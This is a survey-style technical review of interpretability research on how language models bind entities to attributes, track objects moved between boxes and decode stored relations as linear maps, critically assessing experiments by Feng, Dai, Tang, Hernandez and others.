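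In another of Zhou's experiments, each person has two facts. For example, Alice eats the apple and carries the pear, while Bob eats the plum and carries the peach. Zhou estimated the edit that changes a question about Alice into the same question about Bob, then rearranged the facts. Alice was still the first person in the text in half of the cases. If the edit replaced an index for the first person with one for the second, it should have kept working in that half. In Qwen it worked in only 9% of all cases, and so in at most 18% of that half. Edits matched to the facts' new positions worked in 70%. Gemma and Llama showed the same pattern, with lower success rates.

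This is fairly direct evidence against treating the address as a representation of Alice, but it doesn't show that the model has no such representation. In early layers, the state depends mainly on the person in the question, and in later layers it depends mainly on the address. An early training checkpoint of OLMo 2 also seemed to organise questions by person, though the model later switched to order of mention. An index for a person could also exist at the name tokens, which these edits don't change.

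An edit that Zhou estimated only from sentences with "eats", and then rescaled, also worked for five other relations, performing within five percentage points of edits estimated from those relations. The address therefore depends little on the meaning of "eats". *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes a separate index for the relation, but such an index could distinguish the relations in a text without encoding what they are.

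Zhou's results with sentences like "Alice loves Bob" come closer to showing a tuple. The model's state after a question depended on both the fact and the argument the question asked for (the one who loves or the one loved). The fact and the argument together explained 65% to 82% of the variation between questions about new texts, and the person in the question explained none. Edits could change the fact, the argument or both, and they worked on new names 22% to 82% of the time, compared with at most 1.7% for random directions.

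So a model can apparently look up the second place of the third fact, as one would read an entry from a list of tuples. It is less certain that the places represent roles, such as lover and loved. Zhou tested these edits on active sentences, where the lover always comes first, and the questions "Whom does Alice love?" and "Who loves Bob?" also differ in form. Running the same edits on "Bob is loved by Alice" would show whether the state distinguishes lover from loved or only the first name from the second.

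## Decoding whole propositions from activations

In experiments on binding, researchers usually change a few activations and check the model's answer to one question. If a model tags the members of a pair, a researcher who could find the tags could read every fact in a text from the activations, without asking the model questions. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built such a decoder in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. For the text "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", it should output LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

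These outputs look like tuples with a relation and two places. Whether they are evidence that the network represents tuples depends on which parts of the output come from the network and which from the decoder.

### From words to propositions

Feng and colleagues used a small closed world of 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. It has three predicates (LivesIn, WorksAs and LikesToEat), each of which takes a name and one other word. The decoder works as follows:

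1. Train a domain probe for each of the four kinds of word. For Laos, average the layer-20 activations at the word "Laos" over many texts, then subtract the average for all countries. The result is a direction for Laos.
2. Run the probes on every token of a new text. The country probe takes the dot product of the activation with each country's direction, and outputs the country with the highest value, or nothing if that value is below a threshold.
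3. For each country, food or occupation found, compute a binding similarity score with every name found, and choose the name with the highest score.
4. Output the pair, such as (Alice, Laos), and label it with a predicate.

Probing for each possible proposition separately would require 60 × (16 + 41 + 14) = 4,260 probes. This method needs only 131 directions and one similarity score, because it builds propositions from reusable parts.

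### Finding the binding subspace

Computing the score requires knowing where the tags are in the activations. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two particular tags, but not the full set of directions in which tags can differ. The new method finds these directions by erasing the tags and checking which changes restore the binding.

Suppose a text has two names and two countries, and an experimenter moves the names' tags to the midpoint between them and does the same for the countries' tags. The activations no longer show which country belongs to which name, so the model gives the right answer with a probability of about 0.5. The experimenter then adds a small vector x to the first name's activation and subtracts it from the second's, and does the same to the countries' activations with a vector y. F(x, y) is the average probability of the right answer after these changes.

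Changing only the names should have no effect, because the countries still have identical tags and the model has no basis for choosing between them. Changing only the countries should have no effect for the same reason. F should rise only if the model matches direction x at a name with direction y at a country. The simplest function that behaves this way is

F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀHy

where each entry of the matrix H gives the strength of the match between one entry of x and one entry of y. H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, first with respect to x and then with respect to y. It measures how much the effect of a small change at the names depends on the change at the countries. A standard decomposition, H = USVᵀ, sorts the matched directions by strength. Feng and colleagues kept the 50 strongest out of 5,120 and defined the score for two tokens s and t as

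d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_sᵀ U₍ₖ₎ S₍ₖ₎² U₍ₖ₎ᵀ Z_t

where Z_s and Z_t are the activations at layer 15, U₍ₖ₎ contains the k = 50 directions and S₍ₖ₎ their strengths. Suppose there were only one direction, with strength 2, and that Alice and Laos were at +1 along it while Bob and Peru were at −1. The score for Alice and Laos would be 1 × 4 × 1 = 4, and the score for Alice and Peru would be 1 × 4 × (−1) = −4, so the decoder would pair Alice with Laos.

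To test whether the model uses this subspace, Feng and colleagues took texts with three pairs and swapped only this part of the activations between two of the names. The model's answers swapped as predicted. Swapping random subspaces of any size did not switch the pairing without also switching the names themselves. The swap worked for the third pair too, although they had computed H only from texts with two pairs. Swapping a subspace found by gradient descent on two-pair texts did not switch the second and third pairs.

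The similarity score worked less well with three people. It didn't clearly separate the second from the third, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may be too noisy for more than two.

### Scores on stories and translations

The main tests used Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Each text gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, making six propositions to decode. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on texts made from a simple template, then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same kind of facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. They had chosen the probes' thresholds using a separate set of stories and translations, so these formats were not completely new to the method.

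For comparison, they also asked the model about each fact directly and restricted its answers to words of the right kind. The table shows the share of texts with all six propositions right and the average overlap between the output and the true set. Overlap is the number of propositions in both sets divided by the number in either, so an output with five right and one wrong scores 5/7, about 0.71.

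| Texts | All six right: probes | All six right: prompting | Overlap: probes | Overlap: prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish translations | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The probes score nearly as well as prompting on overlap, but they get a whole text right clearly less often. Much of the loss comes from failing to recognise words rather than from pairing them wrongly. In Spanish, the food probe found exactly the right foods in only 58% of texts, and the occupation probe found the right occupations in 74%. If the four probes made their errors independently, all of them would be right in about 68% of stories and 35% of translations, not far above the full method's 55% and 26%.

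The pairing depends on the binding subspace. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with a random subspace of the same size, the decoder never got a whole template text right, and the overlap fell to 0.33. A decoder that recognises every word but attaches three of the six attributes to the wrong person would also score 0.33 (3/9). In some settings where the model's answers contradicted the text, the decoded propositions still mostly matched the text.

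To read more than order of mention, the decoder must also handle unusual word order, as in "Ann and Pete are friends. The latter lives in Peru. The former lives in Laos." Pairing names with countries by order of mention would get every text like this wrong, and random pairing would get 25% right. The probes got 44% right. In 78% of the failures, they assigned both countries to the same person. When the researchers required one country per person, accuracy rose to 76%. The subspace therefore seems to contain both order and the actual pairing.

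Feng and colleagues also plotted the scores for texts like this and found that "the former" had the same binding vector as the person it referred to, whichever reference came first. This hints that the tag belongs to a person rather than a sentence, but the evidence is a few plotted examples.

### Where the relation comes from

The lookup step outputs (Alice, Laos) without the predicate LivesIn. Feng and colleagues explain that the predicate follows from the attribute, because each predicate in their world has its own kind of attribute. Countries occur only with LivesIn, foods only with LikesToEat and occupations only with WorksAs. The researchers' scheme therefore adds the relation, using the network's information that Laos is a country and goes with Alice.

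The problem would show up in slightly more complex texts. "Alice was born in Laos and lives in Peru" links Alice to two countries, and the decoder would label both with LivesIn. It would do the same for "Alice has never lived in Laos" if the model binds "Alice" to "Laos". These errors would not show whether the model distinguishes being born somewhere from living there, because the decoder cannot detect that difference.

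The binding subspace is also unlikely to encode the relation. The researchers computed H from texts about names and countries only, then used the same subspace to pair names with foods and occupations. If the same directions link names to all three, we can't use them to determine whether a text is about living, eating or working.

The order of the two places also comes from the scheme. The decoder writes Alice before Laos because its rule puts names first. The score is symmetric, with d(Z_s, Z_t) = d(Z_t, Z_s), so it would be the same whether Ann loves Pete or Pete loves Ann. Feng and colleagues mention modeling the binding of fillers to roles as future work. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the method suggestive but "highly regimented and far from open-ended".

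The experiment is good evidence for bound pairs, since the pairing persists across changes of style and language, and researchers can swap it by editing the subspace. It isn't evidence that the model represents the relation of living in a place. Testing that would require texts in which the same kind of word can have several different relations to the same entity.

### A grid of entities and relations

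*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) uses texts of this kind. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, who wrote it, had earlier found a direction for order of mention. Each story has three entities with four attributes each, all twelve of the same kind. In one story, a table is manufactured in Australia, designed in Italy, exported to Germany and banned in Mexico, and a brush has its own four countries. Knowing that Italy is a country doesn't reveal that the table was designed there.

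They propose that the activation at each attribute contains two numbers, an entity index and a relation index. The entity index is the entity's position in the order the text introduces entities, and the relation index is the same for relations. Australia has the indices (1, 1), Italy has (1, 2), and France, where the brush was designed, has (2, 2). Each pair of indices is a "cell" in a grid.

Dai and colleagues looked for the grid using partial least squares, a form of regression that finds a few directions in the activations that best predict the indices. They fitted it to the attributes' activations at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, using 1,000 stories in each of five domains, such as countries, cities and jobs. Two to five directions were enough for a near-perfect fit, and the attributes formed a rough grid when plotted along the two strongest directions.

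Unlike the fact addresses that Zhou found, the entity index seems to follow an entity through several mentions. Some stories introduced a window, a glass and a keyboard with one country each, then returned to the window and gave its other countries. The regression still predicted the indices well, so the index doesn't simply number the sentences. But decoding the index doesn't show that the model uses it, and the name "window" occurs again just before the new countries, which may make the index easier to decode.

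The causal tests used an unusual question format. After a story in which Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, the prompt continues "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to", and the right answer is "Berlin". Dai and colleagues moved the activation at "Berlin" in the story to many points on the plane. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the activation was in Berlin's cell and fell smoothly as the activation moved away.

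They then edited one index at a time. Suppose the prompt pairs the table with Australia and asks about the brush. The answer should be "China", where the brush was manufactured. Changing the relation index at "Australia" in the question from 1 to 2 should change the answer to "France". Across all five domains and both models, edits like this lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the expected one. Larger and larger disturbances within the subspace greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbances along random directions, used as a control, had little or no effect.

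### A relation or an order of introduction

These results show that the models use information that distinguishes the brush's four countries, which the propositional probes could not show. It is less clear that this information represents relations such as "designed in". The question about Sean and Jose doesn't mention a relation, so a model could answer it by finding which slot Perm fills for Sean and taking the same slot for Jose, without using what the slot means. Dai and colleagues chose this form because a direct question, such as where Jose is now living, would let the model match phrases in the question with phrases in the story. As a result, the edits don't show that the words "designed in" would lead the model to slot 2.

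The best evidence that the index follows the relation comes from shuffled stories. The original story gives Ross's birthplace, his home, a city he loves and a city he dislikes, then the same for Eric. In the shuffled version, Ross's part stays the same, but Eric's begins with Dallas, the city he loves. Dallas should keep index 3 if the index follows the relation, but would have index 1 if the index only reflected the order of Eric's cities. A regression fitted to the original stories predicted the intended indices in the shuffled ones with an R² (the share of variation in the indices that the regression explains) of about 0.8. In further tests, the researchers left out some relations for some entities, in 13 different patterns. When they fitted the regression to each pattern, R² was around 0.95.

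So within a story, the index stays with "loves" when the order of the cities changes. This could be because the index encodes the meaning of "loves", or because it encodes "the third relation introduced in this story". The stories can't distinguish these explanations. In every city example the paper prints from its main data, birthplace comes first, then home, then the loved city, then the disliked one. The 13 patterns also introduce the four relations in a fixed order. Stories in which Ross's part begins with the city he loves would distinguish the two explanations. The index of that city should be 1 if it encodes order of introduction, and should stay 3 if it encodes the relation.

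Dai and colleagues present another test as evidence that the subspace encodes meaning. In one version, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. The first two relations have similar meanings, as do the last two. In other versions, the shift in meaning comes after the first relation or after the third. In the subspace learned from the main stories, attributes with similar relations were close together in each version, while a random projection gave a less clear pattern. If the subspace encoded only order, all three versions would look the same, so it must encode something else. That might be the meaning of the relations, but in the printed examples a "yet" or a "but" also marks the shift, so the subspace might instead reflect how the text groups its clauses.

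The researchers also replaced the indices 1, 2, 3, 4 with other rising sequences, such as 1, 3, 9, 27, and the regression still worked, though slightly less well. They conclude that the activations preserve the order of the cells, which would be odd for a code based on meaning, since being born somewhere doesn't come "before" loving a place. But a regression can assign any four numbers to four groups if the groups lie in sufficiently different directions, so a jumbled sequence, such as 1, 27, 3, 9, might also have worked and would have been a useful control.

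According to a shorter version of the paper, a regression trained on stories about one domain predicted the indices in another with an R² typically between 0.45 and 0.8. A pure order code should transfer well, but there is no obvious reason for a code for "manufactured in" to work for "born in". The scores are therefore consistent with a mixture of order and relation codes, or with an order code that overlaps with information about the topic.

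Dai and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind, in which the domains share a structure but are shifted relative to one another. To correct the shift from domain 2 to domain 1, they add a vector to each activation:

Δ(e, r) = average of h₁(e, r) − average of h₂(e, r)

where h₁(e, r) and h₂(e, r) are the activations in the two domains for entity index e and relation index r. R² improved, but they calculated a different vector for each of the twelve cells, and choosing the right vector requires knowing the indices that the regression is supposed to predict. Even if all twelve cells had identical activations in domain 2, adding these vectors would arrange them in the correct grid. The paper reports that the vectors alone sometimes predicted the indices better than the uncorrected activations did, and accepts that they may contain index information. A single vector for the whole domain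 would be a fairer test.

A network can learn a separate component for a relation. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a two-layer transformer trained to retrieve made-up facts. At each fact, the transformer stores an address, and the sum of an entity part and a relation part accounts for 99.8% of the address's variance. Patching the address makes the network retrieve the wrong fact. But this network learned only to retrieve facts by entity and relation, so it is weak evidence about how Llama or Qwen handles ordinary text.

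For now, the relation index is best understood as a marker that distinguishes the relations within one text and may also carry some of their meaning. The marker adds information beyond a bound entity-attribute pair, because it separates two facts about the same entity even when both attributes are countries. But it is not a general representation of "designed in" that the model could recognise in any text.

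The evidence also comes mostly from synthetic stories, which GPT-4o-mini wrote from tables. On a dataset of real documents, the regression worked better on documents that more closely resembled its training documents. Dai and colleagues did not study how a model chooses which entities receive an index, or what happens to the index when an attribute becomes an entity with its own attributes.

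## Tracking objects moved between boxes

In most experiments on binding, a fact stays true once the text has stated it. If Ann stops loving pie and starts loving jam, a tag that matches Ann with pie is not enough, because the model also has to undo that match. Researchers usually study such changes with texts about objects that move around. A short program can work out where each object is after each sentence, much as it can work out the state of an Othello board after each move.

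### Beakers and rooms

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied the language models BART and T5 using texts that listed the contents of seven beakers and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. Each model's encoder reads text in both directions, so its vectors for "the second beaker has 2 red" can reflect later instructions.

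A linear probe predicted from these vectors what each beaker held at the end. On T5, it was right for 75.5% of beakers, compared with 64.9% for a probe on an untrained network and 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. On texts from an adventure game set in a few rooms, the probe recovered facts such as whether a chest was open or contained a key. It got every fact right for 96.9% of entities and pairs of entities.

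Li, Nye and Andreas also edited the vectors. One text described draining the first beaker, and another described draining the second. In the encoding of the first text, they replaced the vectors for the second beaker with those from the other text. The edited encoding should represent both beakers as empty, although neither text described that state. T5 then wrote an instruction compatible with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited encodings.

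Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, showed that most of the probe's success on beakers required no tracking. Each instruction affects at most two beakers, so most beakers still held their initial contents. Many others had been emptied by an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker", which determines the beaker's state whatever it held before. These easy cases made up 87.6% of the data, and the probe was right on 86.8% of them but on only 3.1% of the rest.

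The edit has a similar weakness because it always involved draining. It shows that "drain" affected the vectors for the beaker, but not that those vectors would hold the right contents after, say, two pourings. In the game, many facts never varied, and always giving the most common answer from the training data was right 88.5% of the time.

### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster then designed a task without these shortcuts. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and gives up to 12 operations, each of which puts objects into a box, removes them or moves them to another box. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". The contents and operations are random, so knowing where things usually are doesn't help, and no operation simply empties a box. The researchers also scored boxes with changed contents and boxes with unchanged contents separately, because a model can do well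 on the unchanged ones by repeating the initial description.

GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the box's initial contents. GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned together with the box, and was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box. Its training had included a lot of code, and Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) found in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* that training on code helps open models track entities too.

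Tracking seems to be easier in more natural texts. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) asked models and people where an object ended up in a short story. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were nearly perfect. People, who had 40 seconds to read each story, were right 75% to 79% of the time. A model with only 410 million parameters reached human-level accuracy when it just had to give the right ending a higher probability than a wrong one. However, a model may find one object from its last move alone, whereas listing the contents of a box requires combining several sentences. Scores like these also can't show how a model arrives at its answer.

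### What the final token contains

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for the answer inside models doing the boxes task, mainly CodeLlama with 13 billion parameters. A shortened text of this kind is "The key is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1, the jar is in Box 2. Remove the jar from Box 2. Put the watch into Box 1. Box 1 contains the". They trained three sets of linear probes on the residual stream at the final "the", with one probe in each set for each of 100 objects:

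| Probe | What it predicts | Right answers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Which of the seven boxes the object is in, or none | key: 0; peach and watch: 1; jar: none |
| Local | Whether the object is in the box the text asks about | yes for peach and watch |
| Mention | Whether the text mentions the object | yes for key, peach, jar and watch |

The global probes' accuracy stayed below 0.3 on the objects that a text mentioned, where guessing gives about 0.12. It should have been high if the model updated a record of all the boxes as it read and carried that record to the final token. The local probes reached almost 0.9, where guessing gives 0.5, and the mention probes also did well. So the final token contains information about which objects the text mentions and which are in the queried box, but linear probes did not recover the full state of the world from it. Llama 3.1 70B showed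 the same pattern.

The local score makes the local probes look better than they are, because a box holds at most three objects and a probe that always answered "no" would be right about most of the objects in a text. The local probes found 63% of the objects in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they reported were there. The global score may exaggerate what the vector contains about the other boxes, because a vector that held only the queried box's number and contents could still let a global probe place those few objects correctly.

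A model could also keep its record at an earlier token than the final one. Feng and colleagues' propositional probes, for example, read facts from the tokens where the words occur. Tang and colleagues therefore probed the box number in each operation for that box's contents at that point. These probes found 29% of the objects in the boxes, and only 13% of the objects they reported were there. But they read only the last layer, and later tokens can't access that layer's output, so probing a middle layer would have been a fairer test.

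A linear probe might miss information that a model stores in a nonlinear form, but a more powerful decoder can do the tracking itself. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used stories in which people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the end of each sentence identified an object's location correctly 42.0% of the time. A second decoder tracked each person's location and each object's holder from sentence to sentence, placed every held object with its holder, and was right 98.1% of the time. It did just as well (98.5%) when Liu gave it only each sentence's input embeddings, the word vectors that enter the model's first layer. The high score is therefore weak evidence that Qwen tracks objects.

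The model might also apply the operations one after another in successive layers at the final token. If so, the earlier contents of the queried box should be easiest to read in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues found no such order and concluded that the model gathers the relevant objects in parallel once it reaches the question.

### Removing an object

Gathering objects in parallel works well for additions, because the model can retrieve everything the text puts in Box 1. Tang and colleagues found that it does this by position, much as it does for facts that never change. Removal is harder to explain, because something has to stop the model from retrieving an object that the text put in the box.

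They first compared texts with and without a removal. "Remove the apple from Box 1" shouldn't affect the answer to a question about Box 0, but it made the apple less likely as the next word relative to the other objects. The effect was smaller than when the question was about Box 1. Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tested behaved this way. In the original task, there is only one object of each kind, so a model that suppresses the apple for every box still answers correctly.

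The next experiment looked for the signal behind this suppression:

1. For each of the 700 pairs of a box and an object, train a probe to classify the pair as absent, present or removed. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the right label for the jar and Box 2 is "removed".
2. Do this separately for the activation at the object ("jar") and the activation at the box number ("2").
3. Erase what the probe reads from one of these activations, at one layer.
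4. Let the model continue, and check whether it now lists the removed object while still listing the others.

The erasure replaces the activation h with

h − Ph

where Ph is the part of h that lies along the directions the probe uses. If the probe read only the first entry of a two-entry vector, (3, 5) would become (0, 5).

The probes were accurate at both tokens, and somewhat more accurate at the box number. But when Tang and colleagues erased the signal, the model treated the removed object as present again only if they erased it at the object token, in the earlier layers. Erasing it at the box number did not have this effect, even across many layers at once, and neither did pushing the activation there towards "present".

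So a researcher can decode something like the tuple (jar, Box 2, removed) from the box number, but the model doesn't seem to use it. It instead uses a tag on the jar. The word "jar" comes before "Box 2" in the instruction, and the accuracy counts only the pair that the instruction names. A probe at "jar" could therefore score well by detecting only that a jar is being removed, without any information about the box.

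The failed erasure is inconclusive by itself, because the model might use both signals, with the tag on the jar sufficient when the other is missing. Erasing the tag early might then also prevent the signal at the box number from forming, which would explain why the jar comes back. Behaviour can help decide between these explanations, because a model that used the pair should be able to name the box the jar had left.

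Tang and colleagues found a different pattern for additions, where erasing the "present" signal at the box number made the model leave out the added object and keep the others. Erasing it at the object token often made the model leave out the original objects as well. The model therefore seems to tie an added object to a box, but to record a removal mostly as a mark on the object alone. The same difference between additions and removals appeared in the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

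### Predicted failures

If a model tags only the object as gone, it should make mistakes when an object with that name still belongs in a box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases. The table shows how often each model wrongly treated the object as gone.

| Case | Example | CodeLlama, 13 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an item from a box that never held it | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
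| Two items with the same label | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Putting a removed item back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

CodeLlama often leaves objects out of its answers anyway, so some of these errors may have other causes. But in the first case, erasing the tag at the best layer brought the object back in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's. In the second case, it did so in 73% of CodeLlama's and 74% of Llama's. The tag therefore seems to be the main cause in both cases.

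The first case is still weaker evidence than the second. Someone told to remove the hat from Box 0 when it is in Box 3 might reasonably assume that the speaker meant Box 3 and that the hat is now gone. The instruction about the two pills is clear.

The two pills also test whether a model can tell individuals apart. When there is only one pill, a record about the word "pill" and a record about that particular pill lead to the same answers. When there are two, removing one should leave the other where it is, but a tag that records only "pill, removed" doesn't identify which one was removed. Feng and Steinhardt's binding tags did distinguish two women called Carol, so a model may tell two individuals apart when it retrieves facts about them but confuse them when it processes a removal.

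A model could pass this test without representing individuals, by recording that there is a pill in Box 0 and a pill in Box 3, then deleting the first record. A stronger test would work like the one with discs that trade places on a board. Researchers could tell the model that the pill in Box 0 is poisonous and that the two pills then swap boxes, and ask which box is now dangerous.

Llama's 1% error rate in the last case, where the peach is put back, doesn't fit a simple account in which removing an object suppresses it for the rest of the text. Either the later "put" outweighs the tag, or the larger model also uses another method. Erasing the tag fixed half of Llama's failures, but there were only a few. It fixed only 24% of CodeLlama's failures, which were far more common. Tang and colleagues suggest that this case also requires putting the operations in the right order, which erasing the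 tag cannot do.

CodeLlama is also not very good at the task. Without worked examples in the prompt, it listed the exact contents of a non-empty box 12.6% of the time after one operation on that box. The researchers therefore ran many of their experiments on texts where the model got at least the first word right. With two worked examples, Llama was right 91.3% of the time after one operation and 57.3% after seven, but the experiments on the model's internals didn't include such examples. Worked examples may matter, because in CodeLlama they largely eliminated one side effect of removal, a stronger suppression in nearby boxes.

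### Swapping boxes

Tang and colleagues suspect that models have little need to update their records when every operation names the object involved. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses a swap operation that names only the boxes. In its texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and an instruction then says to swap the items of two boxes. Oh and Demberg tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, including the more recent Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2.

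After the contents of boxes R and S are swapped, a model could rewrite its record so that R is paired with the sock, or it could keep the original pairs and, when asked about R, look up what was in S. Oh and Demberg tested which of these happens by patching in activations from a text with a different swap. If the model had already rewritten the record by the end of the swap sentence, patching the full stop there should change the answers about all the affected boxes, but it mainly affected the answer about one box. Patching the last token before the answer had a stronger and more consistent effect, which suggests that the model computes the new pairing mostly at that point.

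Another patch copied only the attention weights of selected heads from a text with different objects, in which Box S came first and Box R second. In Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), patching one group of heads raised the score of "rabbit", the first object in the original text, by 6.79. In a control, the other text kept the boxes in their original order and changed only the objects. Patching the same heads then raised the score of "egg", an object from that text, by only 0.26. These heads therefore select a position in the list and do not carry the object itself.

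The researchers also tested whether the heads find this place by matching binding tags. Changing the tag in the question moved Gemma 2's attention to the other pair, and changing the tags in the list to match largely cancelled the effect. In the two Llama models, changing the tags in the list did not cancel the effect, so the evidence for matching is weaker there.

If the models keep the original pairs, a decoder that reads binding tags from the boxes and objects would probably still report that Box R contains the rabbit after the swap, even when the model correctly answers "sock". The tags would accurately record what each box held at the start, and the model could work out the current contents but would not store them. Most of the texts contained a single swap. Several swaps involving the same box would be a harder test, because the model would have to follow them in the right order to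 find where the box's current object started.

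## Stored facts and relations as linear maps

In the experiments on binding and tracking, the prompt stated every fact the model needed. But a language model can also complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France" when nothing in the prompt links the two, so training must have stored the fact in the weights. Databases usually store such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, in this case (Paris, capital of, France), and many interpretability papers use the same notation. Using it leaves open whether the network stores anything in that form.

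### A relation as Ws + b

In "Miles Davis plays the", the vector at "Davis" can't depend on "plays", which comes later. Earlier work suggested that the model adds many facts about Davis to this vector, such as his instrument and his birthplace, and that later layers retrieve the one needed to continue the text. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether a simple function could describe this retrieval for a fixed relation.

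Let s be the subject's vector at a middle layer, and let F(s) be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the object. Near one particular subject s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

W is the matrix of derivatives of F at s₀. Each entry gives the rate at which one entry of the output changes as one entry of s changes. Any smooth function looks like this close to s₀, so the real question is whether the same W and b also work for other subjects. The test went as follows:

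1. Take eight subject–object pairs for a relation. For each pair, use the other seven as examples in the prompt, and compute W and b from the model's derivatives.
2. Average the eight matrices and the eight vectors.
3. Multiply W by a constant β, because the derivatives underestimate how much the output changes between subjects. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, β was 2.25.
4. Compute βWs + b for a new subject and turn the result into a word with the model's own output layer.
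5. Count how often this word matches the full model's answer. Hernandez and colleagues call the result faithfulness.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts. For 48% of the relations, the map agreed with the model on most subjects. Average faithfulness, the rate of this agreement, was 59% in GPT-J. With β set to 0, the map gives every subject the same answer, and it still agreed with the model 17% of the time. The method did much worse on the word vectors that enter the first layer, so the names alone don't explain its success. It also failed on some relations that the model handles well. For company CEOs, faithfulness never passed 6%, although GPT-J named many of the CEOs correctly.

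The intervention runs the map backwards. Suppose the model should answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. Take the final-layer vector o for Davis and the vector o′ for the guitarist Cat Stevens, and replace s with

s + W†(o′ − o)

where W† is an approximate inverse of W. Averaged over the relations, the new object became GPT-J's top answer 81% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the details of the inverse separately for each relation to make the edits work as well as possible, so 81% is a favourable figure.

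They also used the maps on prompts that mislead the model, for instance by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo. GPT-J gave the true answer to these prompts only 2% of the time, while the relation's map, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave it 54% of the time.

This is good evidence that the subject's vector contains the object and that the model uses it. The evidence that the model represents the relation is weaker. W and b summarise what the remaining layers do when the prompt is about instruments, but they need not correspond to anything inside the network that stands for "plays the instrument".

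### One map for several relations

If each map captures a particular relation, it should fail on the subjects of other relations. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying every map to the subjects of every other relation. They used the original 47 relations and an extended set of 79 with deliberate overlaps. They scored the answers against the correct object, not the model's own prediction.

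In the original set, most maps did best on their own relation, though a few scored above 0.7 on another. In the extended set, the relations formed clear blocks whose maps worked on one another's subjects. The three maps from a characteristic, a university degree or an occupation to its associated gender scored around 0.65 on one another's subjects, and the occupation map scored higher on characteristics than the characteristic map did. Relations whose answers are countries formed another block, and antonyms a third. Scores between unrelated blocks were zero. The same blocks appeared in Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

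Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties. On this account, the map that takes Paris to France computes something like "the country of X", and would work similarly for a landmark or a dish. Some of the overlap is shallower, as when the map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

The gender result is weak support, since there are only two likely answers and a guess would often be right. The country block is more convincing because there are many possible countries. Christ and colleagues also compressed all 47 maps, about 788 million numbers, into a shared model with fewer than a million, which is consistent with the maps sharing parts. But on new subjects from the extended set, the shared model averaged only 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving a relation's most common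 answer.

A harder test uses subjects for which two relations have different answers of the same kind. Australia's capital is Canberra and its largest city is Sydney, so a map for "the city of X" could not get both right. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested 22 such countries on OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), along with 24 athletes who each have a sport and a playing position. They separated each map into the part that depends on the subject, βWs, and the constant b, then combined b from one relation with W from the other. The table shows how many answers were right for the relation that supplied b.

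| Relation that supplied b | With its own W | With the other relation's W | b alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22 countries) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city (22 countries) | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Playing position (24 athletes) | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport (24 athletes) | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The matrices are largely interchangeable, as the property account predicts, but the complete maps distinguish a country's capital from its largest city. The difference comes mostly from the constant vector b. The matrix W seems to bring out what the model associates with Australia, and b selects the kind of answer. The samples are small. The maps for cities got only 12 of 22 countries right, while the full model got them all, so the model must also distinguish the two relations in some other way.

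Rohweder and colleagues also suggest why the maps work for some relations and not others. A map may work when the object is already prominent in the subject's vector, whatever the relation. They built a readout from prompts of the form "Australia is known for", which mention no relation, and measured how highly it ranked the model's answer to each factual question. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the maps' faithfulness. The correlation was lower in the six other models they tried. In three of those, simply decoding the subject's vector with the output layer predicted faithfulness better, though only barely in one.

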